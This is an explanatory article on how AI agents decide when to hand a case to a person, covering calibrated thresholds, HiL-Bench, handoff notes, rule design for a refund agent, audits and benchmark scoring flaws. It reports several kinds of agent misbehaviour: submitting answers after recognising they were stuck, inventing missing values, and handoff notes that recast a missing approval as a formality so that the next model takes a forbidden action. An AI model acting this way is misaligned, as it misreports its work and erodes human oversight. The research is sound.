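This rule doesn't account for what the agent might learn by waiting. In a 40-step simulation, an agent using it handed off 62% of cases after the first step, when it knew almost nothing. Under the best policy, the agent waits as long as the penalty for another step is small. That policy's threshold stayed below 10% for most of the task and jumped to 75% at the end. The policy led to fewer handoffs, lower penalties and 96.0% accuracy, against 93.4% for the simpler rule. A well-chosen fixed threshold did almost as well, at 95.8%.

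Under the model's assumptions, errors do harm only at the end, so waiting is harmless. For a refund agent, the payment has to count as the end, because no later estimate can undo it.

Shaikh also proves that the cost of bad estimates has a limit. When the agent uses the break-even threshold, the extra cost per case is at most

error cost × average error in the estimated chance of success

If the seller's estimates are off by five points on average, bad routing costs it at most $3 a case. The error is measured against the best estimate the available signals allow, so a low ECE doesn't guarantee this limit.

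Confident mistakes are especially harmful. When Shaikh changed the simulation so that 30% of the cases bound to fail looked like successes, accuracy fell from 95% to 86%. The agent needed more help but handed off fewer cases, 37% instead of 47%.

The first version of the paper had no results from real models. The August 2026 version adds one test, in which a small coding model could hand short Python problems to a larger one. The small model alone solved 62% of 257 problems. With a fixed threshold, it handed over 37% of them, on average less than a third of the way through its answer, and the two models together solved 75%. The pair used about as many tokens as the small model alone, because the small model stopped early on answers it would probably have got wrong.

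The test doesn't show that the stopping policy works for agents. The small model wrote single answers without tools, the helper was another model, and the changing threshold, which is central to the theory, has been tested only in the simulation. The estimates also started at chance (AUROC 0.51) and reached 0.76 only when the answer was complete, so an earlier handoff would rely on weaker evidence.

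The helper's average accuracy is also a poor guide to how much it will help. In the test, the larger model solved 81% of all the problems but only 56% of those the small model got wrong.

### What a company needs first

All these methods need cases whose outcomes someone has checked. If the seller's agent fails on 8% of cases, 500 checked cases will contain about 40 failures. That is enough for a rough recalibration curve, but if the measured AUROC is 0.70, the true value could be from about 0.6 to 0.8. The checks have to include cases the agent handled itself, or nobody will learn how often it failed when it reported 99% confidence.

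The checks also have to be accurate. Zhang and colleagues used another model to grade most of their runs, and it agreed with human experts 90–95% of the time. At that level of agreement, a perfect agent could appear to fail on up to 10% of cases, which equals the seller's break-even rate.

A correction can also fail when the kind of case changes. Zhang and colleagues trained their score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, and applied it to Humanity's Last Exam. It ranked the runs as well as a score trained on that exam, but its ECE was 0.50 instead of 0.03. A small batch of newly labelled cases may be enough to correct the confidence numbers there. But when they applied a score trained on SimpleQA to GPQA, the ranking also got worse, which a new curve can't fix. A seller that starts selling washing machines should therefore check whether the old ratings still separate good refunds from bad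 ones.

The same check is needed whenever the model changes, even if the tasks stay the same. Hathidara's training raised the agent's confidence in almost every token, and the AUROC of its entropy in WebShop fell from 0.81 to 0.43. A trigger based on entropy would have stopped working after that update. Before switching models, the seller can run the new one on old refunds with the payment tool disconnected, compare its decisions with the known correct ones, and refit the curve.

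## Left to decide for itself, does an agent ask for help when it should?

A good estimate of the chance of failure helps only if something acts on it. Ordinary code can compare the estimate with a cut-off, but many products just give the agent a tool for contacting a person and let it decide when to use it.

### Noticing, estimating and acting

To decide well, an agent has to notice that something is missing, estimate how likely it is to be wrong if it carries on, and act on that estimate. When the customer refuses a replacement, for example, the agent has to notice that the policy has no rule for her, estimate the chance that a refund would be a mistake, and stop instead of issuing one.

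A failure at any of these points can leave the same log, a refund with no question before it, but the remedies differ. Better estimates won't help an agent that never detected the gap. An agent that already rates its guess as poor needs a firmer rule about stopping.

*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) distinguishes noticing that information is missing from asking for it. It sorts replies into those that ask a question, those that state an assumption and proceed, and those that show no sign of noticing. An agent that writes "I've assumed you want the refund on your card" has noticed that the customer didn't say where to send the refund, but hasn't asked.

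*AgentAbstain* (2026) describes three earlier experiments in which agents failed in different ways. In one, agents tended to make up missing values for a tool call rather than ask for them. In another, models detected ambiguity but wrote poor questions about it. In the third, ten models asked too little, and this got worse as conversations went on.

### Three hundred tasks with hidden gaps

In April 2026, the company Scale AI released HiL-Bench, a benchmark of whether coding agents know when to ask. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, describe its 300 tasks. Half require changes to a real codebase, and half require a database query written in SQL. Each task has three to five gaps, which they call blockers:

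- 42% are missing facts. One task asks for the number of "quick pit stops" without saying how quick.
- 36% are ambiguous requests, such as a filter for "countries in the Middle East".
- 22% are contradictions. One task asks about schools in northern California but names schools in the south.

Most gaps become visible only during the work. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps in the database tasks when it could explore the database, but 11% when it could read only the task description. A check for missing information before the agent starts would therefore miss most of them.

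The agent can ask questions of a simulated colleague, played by another language model. This model compares each question with a list of the gaps in the task. If the question targets one of them, the model gives the exact missing information. Otherwise it replies "irrelevant question". When the agent asks a relevant question, it hands over the decision that blocks the task and keeps the rest of the work.

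Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that models almost never solved without the tool and that at least one model could usually solve when given all the information. They also rejected gaps that an experienced developer could fill with a common default, such as three retries.

### Scoring the questions

An agent could find every gap by asking about everything, so the benchmark also counts wasted questions. *Recall* is the share of gaps that the agent resolves by asking, and *precision* is the share of its questions that target a gap. The *Ask-F1* score combines them:

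Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has five gaps, and an agent asks 50 questions and resolves four of them. Its recall is 80%, but only four of the 50 questions are relevant, so its precision is 8%. Its Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.08 × 0.80 ÷ 0.88, or 14.5%. An ordinary average of the two would be 44%. If the agent resolved the same four gaps with four questions, it would score 89%.

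Ask-F1 weights precision and recall equally, which may not match a company's costs. On a task with four gaps, an agent that asks two relevant questions and stops has an Ask-F1 of 67%. An agent that asks eight questions and resolves all four gaps has the same score, but only the second agent can complete the task. If a question costs $2 of a colleague's time and a failed task costs $60, the first agent costs $64 and the second $16.

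### What happened when agents could ask

The table shows the share of tasks each model solved in at least one of three attempts, first with all the information and then with the option to ask for it.

| | All information | Had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Database tasks** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
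| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| **Software tasks** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

(The paper's text gives the best results with the option to ask as 38% and 12%, where its table has 39.3% and 9.4%.)

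All four models did much worse on the software tasks. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the models know so much about ordinary programming practice that they fill gaps with confident guesses, while an undefined business term in a database is easier to recognize as a gap.

The fall in solved tasks makes the models look worse at asking than they are, because a single missed gap fails the whole task. Claude resolved 61% of the gaps in the database tasks, which have about four each. If it resolved each gap independently, it would resolve all four in about 14% of attempts and at least once in three attempts 36% of the time, close to the 39.3% it achieved. At 90% of gaps resolved, the same calculation gives 96% for three attempts, so a moderate improvement in noticing gaps can produce a large jump in solved tasks.

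### How each model failed

Trinh and colleagues had a language model classify more than 3,600 failed runs. The GPT models mostly failed by acting on false beliefs. When a task asked for mentorship badges, GPT-5.4 dropped the word "mentorship" and searched for any badge. In another run, it used a database column even though its instructions said the column didn't exist. The two models asked between one and two questions per task. Being able to ask made little difference to how they failed, because they rarely noticed that anything was missing.

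Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 6.6 questions per database task, the most of the four models, but many were too broad to target a particular gap. It detected its need for help more often than the GPT models did, but wasted almost two thirds of its questions.

The database runs included 20 "alignment" failures, in which Claude Opus 4.6 pursued the wrong goal or made something up. In nine of them (45%), it recognized that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway. This is a small sample. Claude also had no tool for asking in these runs, so it couldn't have got the missing information, but it could have reported that the task was impossible.

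With the tool available, the figure was 40% (eight of 20). The other three models ranged from 29% to 35%, so these runs are weak evidence that Claude has this problem more than the others do. But they do show that an agent can recognize a gap, have someone to ask, and still submit a bad answer.

### Training an agent to ask

The team also trained Qwen3 32B, an open model, to ask better questions. The model earned 0.3 points for each question that targeted a gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of the task, it earned a bonus equal to the share of gaps it had found.

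On a task with four gaps, a question that finds a new gap therefore earns 0.55 points, including its share of the bonus. Asking raises the expected score if the question has more than about a 15% chance of finding one (0.1 ÷ 0.65). That threshold suits a simulated colleague with unlimited time, but a company with busy employees would want a larger penalty for wasted questions.

Trinh and colleagues report that after training on 120 tasks, the model's Ask-F1 rose from 18% to 46% on database tasks and from 4% to 21% on software tasks. The share of tasks it solved rose from 11% to 24% for database tasks and from 1% to 7% for software tasks. Each test had only 30 tasks, so the model solved about four more database tasks and two more software tasks than before.

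Training on one kind of task also improved the model's questions on the other kind, though by less. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned to detect uncertainty it couldn't resolve by itself. Precision improved as well as recall, so the model didn't just ask more often. But every task in the benchmark had several gaps, so the model may have learned only to expect them. The experiment can't show whether it would still ask questions when nothing was missing.

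*CLEAT* (2026) tests a trained agent on vague and complete instructions. The agent asked a question on 85.6% of the vague ones and chose correctly between asking and answering 84% of the time overall. Agents trained with other methods asked about vague instructions at similar rates but made quite different numbers of mistakes overall.

Training can also reduce the number of questions an agent asks. The model in *Asking What Matters* (2026) learned to prefer questions that matter to the task and that users can answer. On incomplete software tasks, it matched GPT-5's results while asking an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1. Past a certain point, extra questions often didn't help because they brought in irrelevant or unusable information.

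### The same model in different software

Whether an agent asks also depends on the software around the model. In the main tests in Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, the instructions tell every agent that a knowledgeable colleague is available. GPT-5.5 solved 29% of the tasks under those conditions. In *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) ran the same model in OpenAI's Codex with the default settings, and it solved 7%, though the two tests may not have used exactly the same tasks. Some coding products discourage or prevent questions once the agent has moved from planning to writing code.

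The researchers next gave Codex their own tool for asking questions and much sterner instructions, including a warning that it would fail the task if it didn't ask. It solved 53% of tasks and asked an average of 4.7 questions, up from 0.5. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, improved only from 3% to 15% with the best instructions they found. It responded more to a rule against inferring the answer from existing code than to orders to ask.

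Ordering an agent to ask questions works well on a benchmark where every task has at least three gaps. In ordinary use, the same order could lead to many needless questions, and the researchers didn't test it on tasks without gaps.

Newer models do far better. In October 2026, Scale Labs ranked Muse Wonder 1.0 first on HiL-Bench with a score of 79.7, followed by Muse Spark 1.3 with 66.9 and GPT-6 Astra with 65.3. Scale Labs doesn't name the measure in the ranking, but in June the scores matched the share of tasks solved in three attempts, and the highest was below 28. If the measure is still the same, the best score has nearly tripled in four months. Some of the gain may come from training on similar tasks, since 200 of the benchmark's 300 tasks are public. Even so, the paper's conclusion that no leading model recovers more than a fraction of the performance it reaches with full information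 is out of date.

### A threshold nobody chose

HiL-Bench mainly tests whether an agent notices a gap. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested the later steps by telling models how reliable a prediction was likely to be and recording what the models did with it.

Eight language models had to predict real human decisions taken from records, such as whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, or which of two films a viewer would prefer. Each case came with a hint from a simple statistical model, for example that 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700 were approved. The language model made its prediction and then chose whether to act on it or hand the case to a person.

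DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju compared cases with different hints to estimate the accuracy at which each model handed over half its cases, which they call the model's *implicit threshold*. Under the cost rule from earlier, each threshold corresponds to a ratio between the cost of an error and the cost of a handoff, shown in the last column.

| Model | Implicit threshold | Behaves as if an error costs |
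|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2 handoffs |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2 handoffs |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5 handoffs |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 7 handoffs |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 handoffs |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12 or 13 handoffs |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | no finite number |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | no finite number |

A threshold over 100% comes from extending a fitted line. It means the model would probably hand over most cases even if the hint gave an accuracy of 100%.

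Model size doesn't predict the threshold. The larger Qwen model is more cautious than the smaller one, while GPT-5-mini is much less cautious than the smaller GPT-5-nano. For the seller, whose errors cost ten times as much as a handoff, GPT-5-nano's threshold is nearly right by coincidence. If the seller switched to GPT-5-mini to get better answers, its agent would keep many cases that a person should take, even though nobody had decided to change the policy.

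DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also removed the hints and used each model's handoffs to infer its estimate of its own accuracy. Two thirds of these estimates, across models and kinds of case, were too high. Mixtral 8x7B overestimated its accuracy the most, but it was also one of the two most cautious models. GPT-5-mini's average estimate of 80% was close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but its estimates were up to 38 points too low for some loan decisions and up to 27 points too high for some decisions about toxic comments.

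### A learned calculation

The researchers then tried to align two models' choices with a stated rule that an error is four times as bad as a handoff. Under that rule, a model should hand over any case where the hint implies an accuracy below 75%. The table gives the share of correct choices.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Hint only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
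| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Qwen needed both the cost information and room to reason about it, and neither helped much alone. GPT-5-mini benefited from each separately, perhaps because it does some reasoning even at its lowest setting. The runs with more reasoning used only 50 cases per condition, against 250 for the others, so their results are less precise.

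Fine-tuning worked even better. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that show how to take the accuracy from the hint, calculate the error rate, multiply it by how many times worse an error is than a handoff, and compare the result with 1. If the accuracy is 91% and an error is four times as bad as a handoff, the result is 4 × 0.09 = 0.36, so the model should act. If an error is 20 times as bad, the result is 1.8, so the model should hand over the case. The trained model made the right choice in 100% of cases in nearly every test, including on film preferences, which weren't in its training data.

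Without the hint, the model was right only about 84% of the time. It still did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up the accuracy, usually picking a number between 75% and 85%. Even 84% overstates the model's ability, because many of the choices were easy. If an error is as bad as 50 handoffs, the threshold is 98%, and both the invented accuracy and the true one will usually fall below it. When an error was as bad as four handoffs, the invented number mattered, and the model was right only 48% to 68% of the time.

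So the model had learned a calculation but little about its own chance of being right. This training won't give a company reliable accuracy figures for each kind of case, and a company that already has them doesn't need to train a model, because a line of code can make the comparison.

### How often Claude Code stops to ask

The best data from real use comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which examined about 500,000 interactive Claude Code sessions. The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It also asked more often than users interrupted it. On the most complex tasks, the agent asked questions in 16.4% of turns and users interrupted in 7.1%, according to Cosmic, a software company that apparently took the figures from a chart in Anthropic's study.

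Claude Code stopped by itself to clarify vague or incomplete requests in 13% of cases. It stopped more often to offer a choice between approaches (35%) or to gather diagnostic information or test results (21%). It also stopped because it lacked a password or other access (12%), or to get approval for an action (11%).

Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). The agent probably should have asked first in some of those cases, but in others it may have had no way to tell that anything was missing.

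The agent asks more often on harder tasks, which suggests that it has some sense of when it needs help. But Anthropic warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features such as a planning mode may affect how often it asks. Claude also did the classifying. The study doesn't count the times when the agent should have asked and didn't, so it can't be used to calculate recall.

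### Do the laboratory failures carry over?

Real work is more forgiving than HiL-Bench. Many real gaps have a sensible default, and some wrong guesses, such as one about the colour of a button, take only a minute to fix. HiL-Bench's simulated colleague answers about one gap at a time and rejects vague questions, while a real colleague would also answer a broad question or mention a second problem. Users are often close by, and half of Claude Code's turns last less than about 45 seconds, so a user who is watching can correct a bad assumption before the agent builds much on it.

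But the simulated colleague is unrealistically helpful, because it answers instantly, knows everything and never gets tired of questions. An agent working overnight may get no reply until morning, so it has to choose between guessing and stopping. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) trains models with simulated users who answer only a limited number of questions, without telling the model the limit in advance. HiL-Bench also counts a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeds, while a company usually gets one attempt and has no hidden test to pick out the right answer.

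Customer service differs even more from these experiments. Every gap in HiL-Bench has an exact recorded answer, unlike the case of the customer who refuses a replacement. A support agent also faces a customer who wants an immediate reply, which may push it to invent an answer. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often a support agent would fail to ask. The large differences between models, and between products that use the same model, are more likely to carry over, because they appeared even when the tasks and the person answering were simulated in the same way.

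## How should the triggers be combined and tested?

The same model can ask for help often in one product and hardly ever in another, so a seller that wants predictable handoffs has to specify the triggers itself. For the refund agent, five rules would cover most cases:

1. If the customer asks for a person, put her in the queue at once and offer to keep working while she waits.
2. If a payment would bring the refunds on an order above $500, block it in code and ask an employee to approve it.
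3. If no clause of the policy settles the request, hand it off before promising anything.
4. If a lookup still fails after the customer has checked her details, or ten steps pass without any change in the state of the case, stop and hand off.
5. If the agent's recalibrated chance of success is below 90%, have an employee check the action before it runs.

A message that suggests danger skips the list and goes to someone trained to respond. Anger alone triggers only a low-compute automatic check of the agent's last answer.

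The order depends on how reliably the software can detect each condition and how much harm a mistake does. A clear request for a person comes first because it is hard to misread, and ignoring it overrides the customer's choice. Payments over $500 come second because code can add up refunds reliably, and such a payment is the most expensive mistake the agent can make with a single call. Policy gaps come third. They are harder to detect than stalls, because a model has to interpret the policy, while detecting a stall is mostly a matter of counting. But an agent that misses a policy gap can pay or promise money within a single turn, while a stalled agent mostly wastes time. Confidence comes last because it is the weakest evidence that something is wrong.

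The order of the rules determines which reason is listed first in the employee's note and which queue the case joins. It doesn't change which cases go to a person, since any one rule is enough. A high confidence rating never cancels a handoff that an earlier rule requires. A rule later in the order may apply first, because the software looks for a request whenever a message arrives and checks the refund limit just before a payment.

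The seller can adjust the fifth rule to the staff available. In the earlier queueing example, four employees could take 124 cases a day with an average wait of about seven minutes. If the first four rules send them 90 cases, they have room for 34 more. The seller could set the confidence cut-off to send about 24 of the lowest-rated cases, and pick the other ten at random. For this to work, the ratings only need to rank cases well.

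### Five cases

| Case | Rule that fires | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| A customer writes "Get me a manager" about a broken $18 mug. The policy clearly allows a refund. | 1 | She joins the queue for a manager |
| A $620 washing machine never arrived, and the courier confirms the loss. The agent is 99% sure that a refund is due. | 2 | An employee approves or rejects the payment |
| An $89.99 item arrived damaged, and the customer refuses the replacement. | 3 | An employee decides what the seller owes her |
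| There is no order 48817. The agent asks the customer to check the number, and she sends the same one again. | 4 | An employee takes over the search |
| A customer writes in capitals that her lamp is in pieces and she wants a new one. The lamp is in stock, and the agent's rating is 96%. | None | The agent sends a new lamp |

The mug and lamp cases are equally easy, but only the customer with the mug asked for a person. The washing machine case needs only a human's approval, because the agent already has a sensible proposal.

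The damaged item shows why a policy gap has to override the agent's confidence. A refund of under $90 on a recent order looks routine, so the agent might report 95% confidence and pay it. That figure may be accurate for refunds in general, but the policy has no rule for whether this customer is owed one.

If the agent's rating had been 82%, the fifth rule would also have sent the lamp case to an employee. But if the agent misread the order and is about to send the wrong lamp with a rating of 96%, none of the five rules stops it.

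### What a second trigger adds

If any one of several rules can trigger a handoff, adding another rule can raise both the share of failures caught and the number of needless handoffs, but it can't lower either. Five rules that each flag 5% of the cases that need no handoff would together flag up to 25% of them, or about 23% if their false alarms were independent.

The benefits of combining triggers add up less well, because two triggers can catch the same failure. In the earlier example, the agent would get 80 of 1,000 cases wrong. Suppose the stall rule catches 32 of those failures (40%) and also flags 92 sound cases, while the confidence rule catches 24 failures (30%) and flags 46 sound ones. Together they would catch 56 failures (70%) only if they never caught the same one.

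| | Failures caught | Sound cases flagged | Handoffs | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stall rule only | 32 | 92 | 124 | $3,624 |
| Confidence rule only | 24 | 46 | 70 | $3,780 |
| Either rule, no overlap | 56 | 138 | 194 | $2,604 |
| Either rule, independent | about 46 | about 133 | about 180 | about $3,095 |
| Either rule, mostly the same failures | 36 | 132 | 168 | $3,648 |

In the last row, the stall rule already flags 20 of the 24 failures that the confidence rule catches, and six of its 46 false alarms. Adding the confidence rule therefore catches four more failures but creates 40 more false alarms. Only 9% of these 44 extra handoffs prevent an error, below the seller's break-even rate of 10%. The confidence rule would save $1,020 on its own compared with having no handoffs, but adding it to the stall rule loses $24.

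This much overlap is plausible, because a missing order both stalls the agent and lowers its confidence. False alarms more often have separate causes. For example, a slow database can trigger the stall rule, while an oddly worded message can trigger the confidence rule.

If both rules had to fire before a handoff, only 26 cases would go to a person, and 20 of them would be real failures. The agent would keep the other 60 failures, and the total cost would be $3,756, more than with the stall rule alone. Requiring both could still make sense on a day when hardly any employees are available.

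To measure what a rule adds, the seller has to log every rule that would have fired, including those that come after the one that caused the handoff. It can then count the failures that each rule alone caught. A rule that catches few extra failures may still be worth keeping if it catches them earlier, for example before the parcel leaves the warehouse.

### What the employee should receive

For the customer who refuses the replacement, the employee might receive this note:

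```
Request:          $89.99 refund for a damaged item. She refuses a replacement.
Verified:         Her identity. The order, delivered three days ago.
Not verified:     She says the base was cracked when she opened the box.
Done so far:      Offered a replacement. No payment made, no refund promised.
Reason:           Policy gap. No rule covers a customer who refuses a replacement.
Do not:           Issue a refund before a returns supervisor has decided.
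Meanwhile:        Keep the replacement reserved.
Decision needed:  Full refund, partial refund, or replacement only?
```

In the note, the agent separates what it has checked from what the customer claims. If it wrote only "item arrived cracked", the employee might assume that it had seen a photograph. The list of actions should include promises and anything still in progress, because an employee who doesn't know that a replacement has already shipped may also refund the customer.

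The last line saves the employee from working out why they received the case. "Customer unhappy with replacement" describes the conversation but contains no request. The employee should also have access to the transcript, in case the summary is wrong.

### Conditions that lose their force

A summary can mention every fact and still mislead its reader. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, studied how this happens between AI agents. In each of 1,296 main runs, a model reviewed an invented office task and correctly identified an unmet condition, such as a missing security approval for sending a document to a supplier. A model then wrote a handoff note. In a separate call, a model chose an action based on the note, without seeing the full policy.

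The approval was still missing, but many notes no longer presented that as a reason to stop. One described the approval as a formality that someone could complete later. Its recipient acknowledged the approval was missing and asked to send the document anyway.

| How the note treated the condition | Condition weakened or lost | Forbidden action chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Passed on directly | 0% | 0% |
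| Shortened, but with a fixed structure | 27.8% | 0% |
| Placed after a plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Left for the next agent to resolve | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Summarized over several steps | 97.2% | 31.9% |

Sun and colleagues also tried to repair 64 of the notes, running each with two recipients. Without repairs, the recipients chose a forbidden action in 85.2% of runs. This fell to zero when the researchers added four pieces of information: that the action must stop, which condition is unmet, who can resolve it, and what the recipient may safely do in the meantime.

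The instruction to stop had the largest effect. In a related test with newly written notes, adding only that instruction reduced forbidden actions from 81.2% to zero, while adding only the unmet condition left them at 73.4%. A note such as "supervisor approval is missing" may therefore fail where "do not pay until a supervisor approves" works.

Telling the recipient to check for authorization also worked, reducing forbidden actions to 1.6%. But the notes were unchanged, so they were still misleading for anyone else who might use them.

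The recipient in all these tests was another model, so the percentages don't show how often a person would make the same mistake. The instructions also told the model to treat the note as authoritative and not to stop because of caveats alone. An employee who reads that approval is missing can open the policy or call the supervisor, though a busy one may trust the word "formality". The researchers also pressured the writers of the notes, for example with deadlines or claims that everyone agreed. Results varied widely between models. Across all conditions, GPT-5.4-mini never chose a forbidden action, while a DeepSeek model with reasoning switched on chose one in 58% of runs.

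Passing the condition on directly kept it intact in every run, and the seller can do the same with ordinary code. When a rule fires, the code fills in the "Reason", "Do not" and "Meanwhile" lines from a template for that rule, and the model writes only the rest of the note.

### Recording why the agent stopped

Recording the reason for each handoff also helps the seller fix the most common causes. Shahid, Suttie and Black (2026), of Brightbeam AI, propose a common format for such records in a draft titled *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*. Under CHAP, an agent that declines to decide gives a category of reason, such as insufficient evidence, a policy conflict or a limit on its authority. The record also distinguishes a deliberate refusal to decide from a timeout, a failure or an answer given with low confidence.

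For the seller, the missing order is a case of insufficient evidence, and the $620 refund exceeds the agent's authority. The customer who refuses a replacement fits the categories less well, because the policy doesn't cover the case but doesn't contradict itself either, so the seller might add a category for gaps. The right fix depends on which cause is most common, and a single handoff rate would hide that. If most handoffs come from missing orders, the seller needs a better search tool. If most come from gaps, it needs new policy clauses, and if most come from the refund limit, it may need a higher limit.

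CHAP also records how the employee changed the agent's draft and marks whether she kept the decision and improved its wording or made a different decision. If she almost always keeps the decision on one kind of case, many of those handoffs may be unnecessary. But an unchanged draft is weak evidence that a handoff was unnecessary when employees approve by reflex, as most testers did in Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands.

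For handoffs between people, CHAP adds a note to each open task. In one example, the outgoing shift warns that an agent's draft quotes an outdated shipping policy and that nobody should approve it as it stands. In a chat channel, that warning could be hard to find among 200 other messages.

CHAP is a draft, and Shahid and colleagues list empirical evaluation as future work. The format can store an agent's confidence but leaves calibration to the company that uses it. An example policy in the draft requires a full review when confidence is below 0.70 and a spot check from 0.70 up to 0.85. Above that, it requires no review or reviews only a sample. Those cut-offs would be too low for the seller, because a refund with an 85% chance of being right is still worth reviewing. The format also can't ensure that the agent picks the right category or stops when it should.

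### Checking the cases the agent kept

Employees see the cases that the agent hands over, so they can notice needless handoffs, but nobody normally looks at the cases it keeps. If the agent rates its confidence at 96% and sends the wrong lamp, the seller finds out only if the customer complains. To estimate how many handoffs the agent misses, the seller has to have employees check a random sample of the cases it kept.

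With only the stall rule in place, the agent keeps 876 of every 1,000 cases and gets 48 of them wrong, or 5.5%. The seller doesn't know this error rate. The table shows what the seller would probably learn about it from audits of different sizes.

| Kept cases audited | Failures found | Likely range of the true failure rate (95%) | Cost at $6 per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 1.6% to 11.3% | $600 |
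| 200 | 11 | 2.8% to 9.6% | $1,200 |
| 400 | 22 | 3.5% to 8.2% | $2,400 |

The right audit size depends on the decision. If more than 10% of the kept cases were failures, the seller would do better to hand over all of them. An audit of 200 cases is just large enough to rule out a failure rate that high, while 100 cases are too few. Auditing 400 would cost $1,200 more than auditing 200 and lead to the same decision, so it makes sense only if the seller needs a more exact figure for something else.

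The audit also gives an estimate of the catch rate. The stall rule catches 32 failures in 1,000 cases, and the 200 audited cases suggest that it misses between 24 and 84 others. The rule therefore catches between 28% and 57% of all failures. This calculation requires a record of what the agent would have done in the 124 cases it handed over, because without one nobody can tell which handoffs prevented a mistake.

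As with recalibration, the sample has to include cases with high ratings, or it would miss cases like the wrong lamp. Ideally, the auditor doesn't see the rating, because a rating of 96% could discourage a careful check. The seller should wait a week or two before auditing a case, because some mistakes become visible only when the parcel arrives.

A random sample is a poor way to find rare but expensive mistakes. Suppose 20 of the 876 kept cases are refunds between $300 and $500. A random audit of 200 cases would include only four or five of them on average. The seller could instead check all 20 and draw 180 cases at random from the remaining 856. To estimate the overall failure rate, the seller would then count each failure among those 180 as about 4.8 failures.

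Auditors should also look for requests and policy gaps that the agent missed. An agent that ignores "can I talk to somebody?" and then gives the correct refund has still broken the rule on explicit requests. A second employee should independently check some of the policy-gap cases, since some apparent failures may be disagreements about what the policy means.

The seller can also test a new rule on 200 audited cases before it causes any handoffs, counting how many of the 11 failures it would have caught and how many of the 189 sound cases it would have flagged. CHAP calls a similar arrangement "shadow" mode, in which the system records an agent's output without delivering it.

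### When handoffs fall

A drop in handoffs, like a drop in requests for a person, can mean that the agent has improved or that customers are giving up. For example, if handoffs fall from 124 to 80 per 1,000 conversations after the seller redesigns its chat window, either explanation is possible.

| Per 1,000 conversations | Before | After, if the agent improved | After, if customers gave up |
|---|---|---|---|
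| Handoffs | 124 | 80 | 80 |
| Customers who asked for a person but left first | 10 | 8 | 35 |
| Customers who returned with the same problem within a week | 60 | 45 | 85 |

The seller saves $264 in handoff costs either way, so both results would look like successes in a report that shows only handoffs. The other two rows show the difference, but only if the seller can recognize a returning customer who switches from chat to phone.

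The seller can find customers these counts miss by sending a short message a few days later asking whether the problem is solved. Customers who reply may differ from those who don't, but a large change in the answers after the redesign would still be a warning.

A target for fewer handoffs can also push developers to weaken the triggers. CHAP's example rules for judging whether an agent is ready for more independence set upper limits on how often people reject or change its work, but they require the rate at which it declines to decide to stay within an expected range. An agent that never declines would fail, as would one that declines too often.

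### How τ-bench scores a handoff

Audits require real customers, so companies test new agents on simulated ones first. In τ-bench, a widely used test, a language model plays the customer and the agent has to follow a written policy. The original version has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, according to systems-analysis.ru's *τ-bench*. The software scores a run by comparing the final database with the correct one, and for some tasks it also checks the agent's replies for required text.

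This works well when the agent should change something. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes a check in which researchers corrupted one database entry in a successful run, and the score dropped from 1 to 0.

The scoring is unreliable when the correct outcome leaves the database unchanged. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks were impossible by design. In one, a customer wants to cancel a flight and get a refund. The agent should look up the ticket, see that it is non-refundable and refuse. But an agent that returns an empty reply also passes, because it leaves the database unchanged too.

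An agent that did nothing therefore scored 38% on the airline tasks, more than the 35% originally reported for an agent based on GPT-4o. Its advantage grows on pass^k, a stricter measure that requires success in all of k attempts at the same task. On the *τ-bench* leaderboard, the best airline agent scored 46% with one attempt but 22.5% when it had to succeed four times. The idle agent would still score 38%, because it does the same thing every time.

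The same flaw affects handoffs. If a transfer to a human doesn't change the database and the task requires no particular text, the scorer can't distinguish the transfer from a refusal or from silence. It penalizes some needless handoffs, because an agent that transfers a customer without making a required refund leaves the database in the wrong state. But it can overlook a missing handoff, since an agent that wrongly refuses a request can pass a task it should have handed to a person.

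### What has changed since

The maintainers now tell users to switch to τ²-bench, which has code fixes and telecom tasks in which the simulated customer can also use tools. Its scoring still depends heavily on the final state. *UniACE* (2026), which adapts both benchmarks, describes replaying the expected actions and comparing the result with the agent's.

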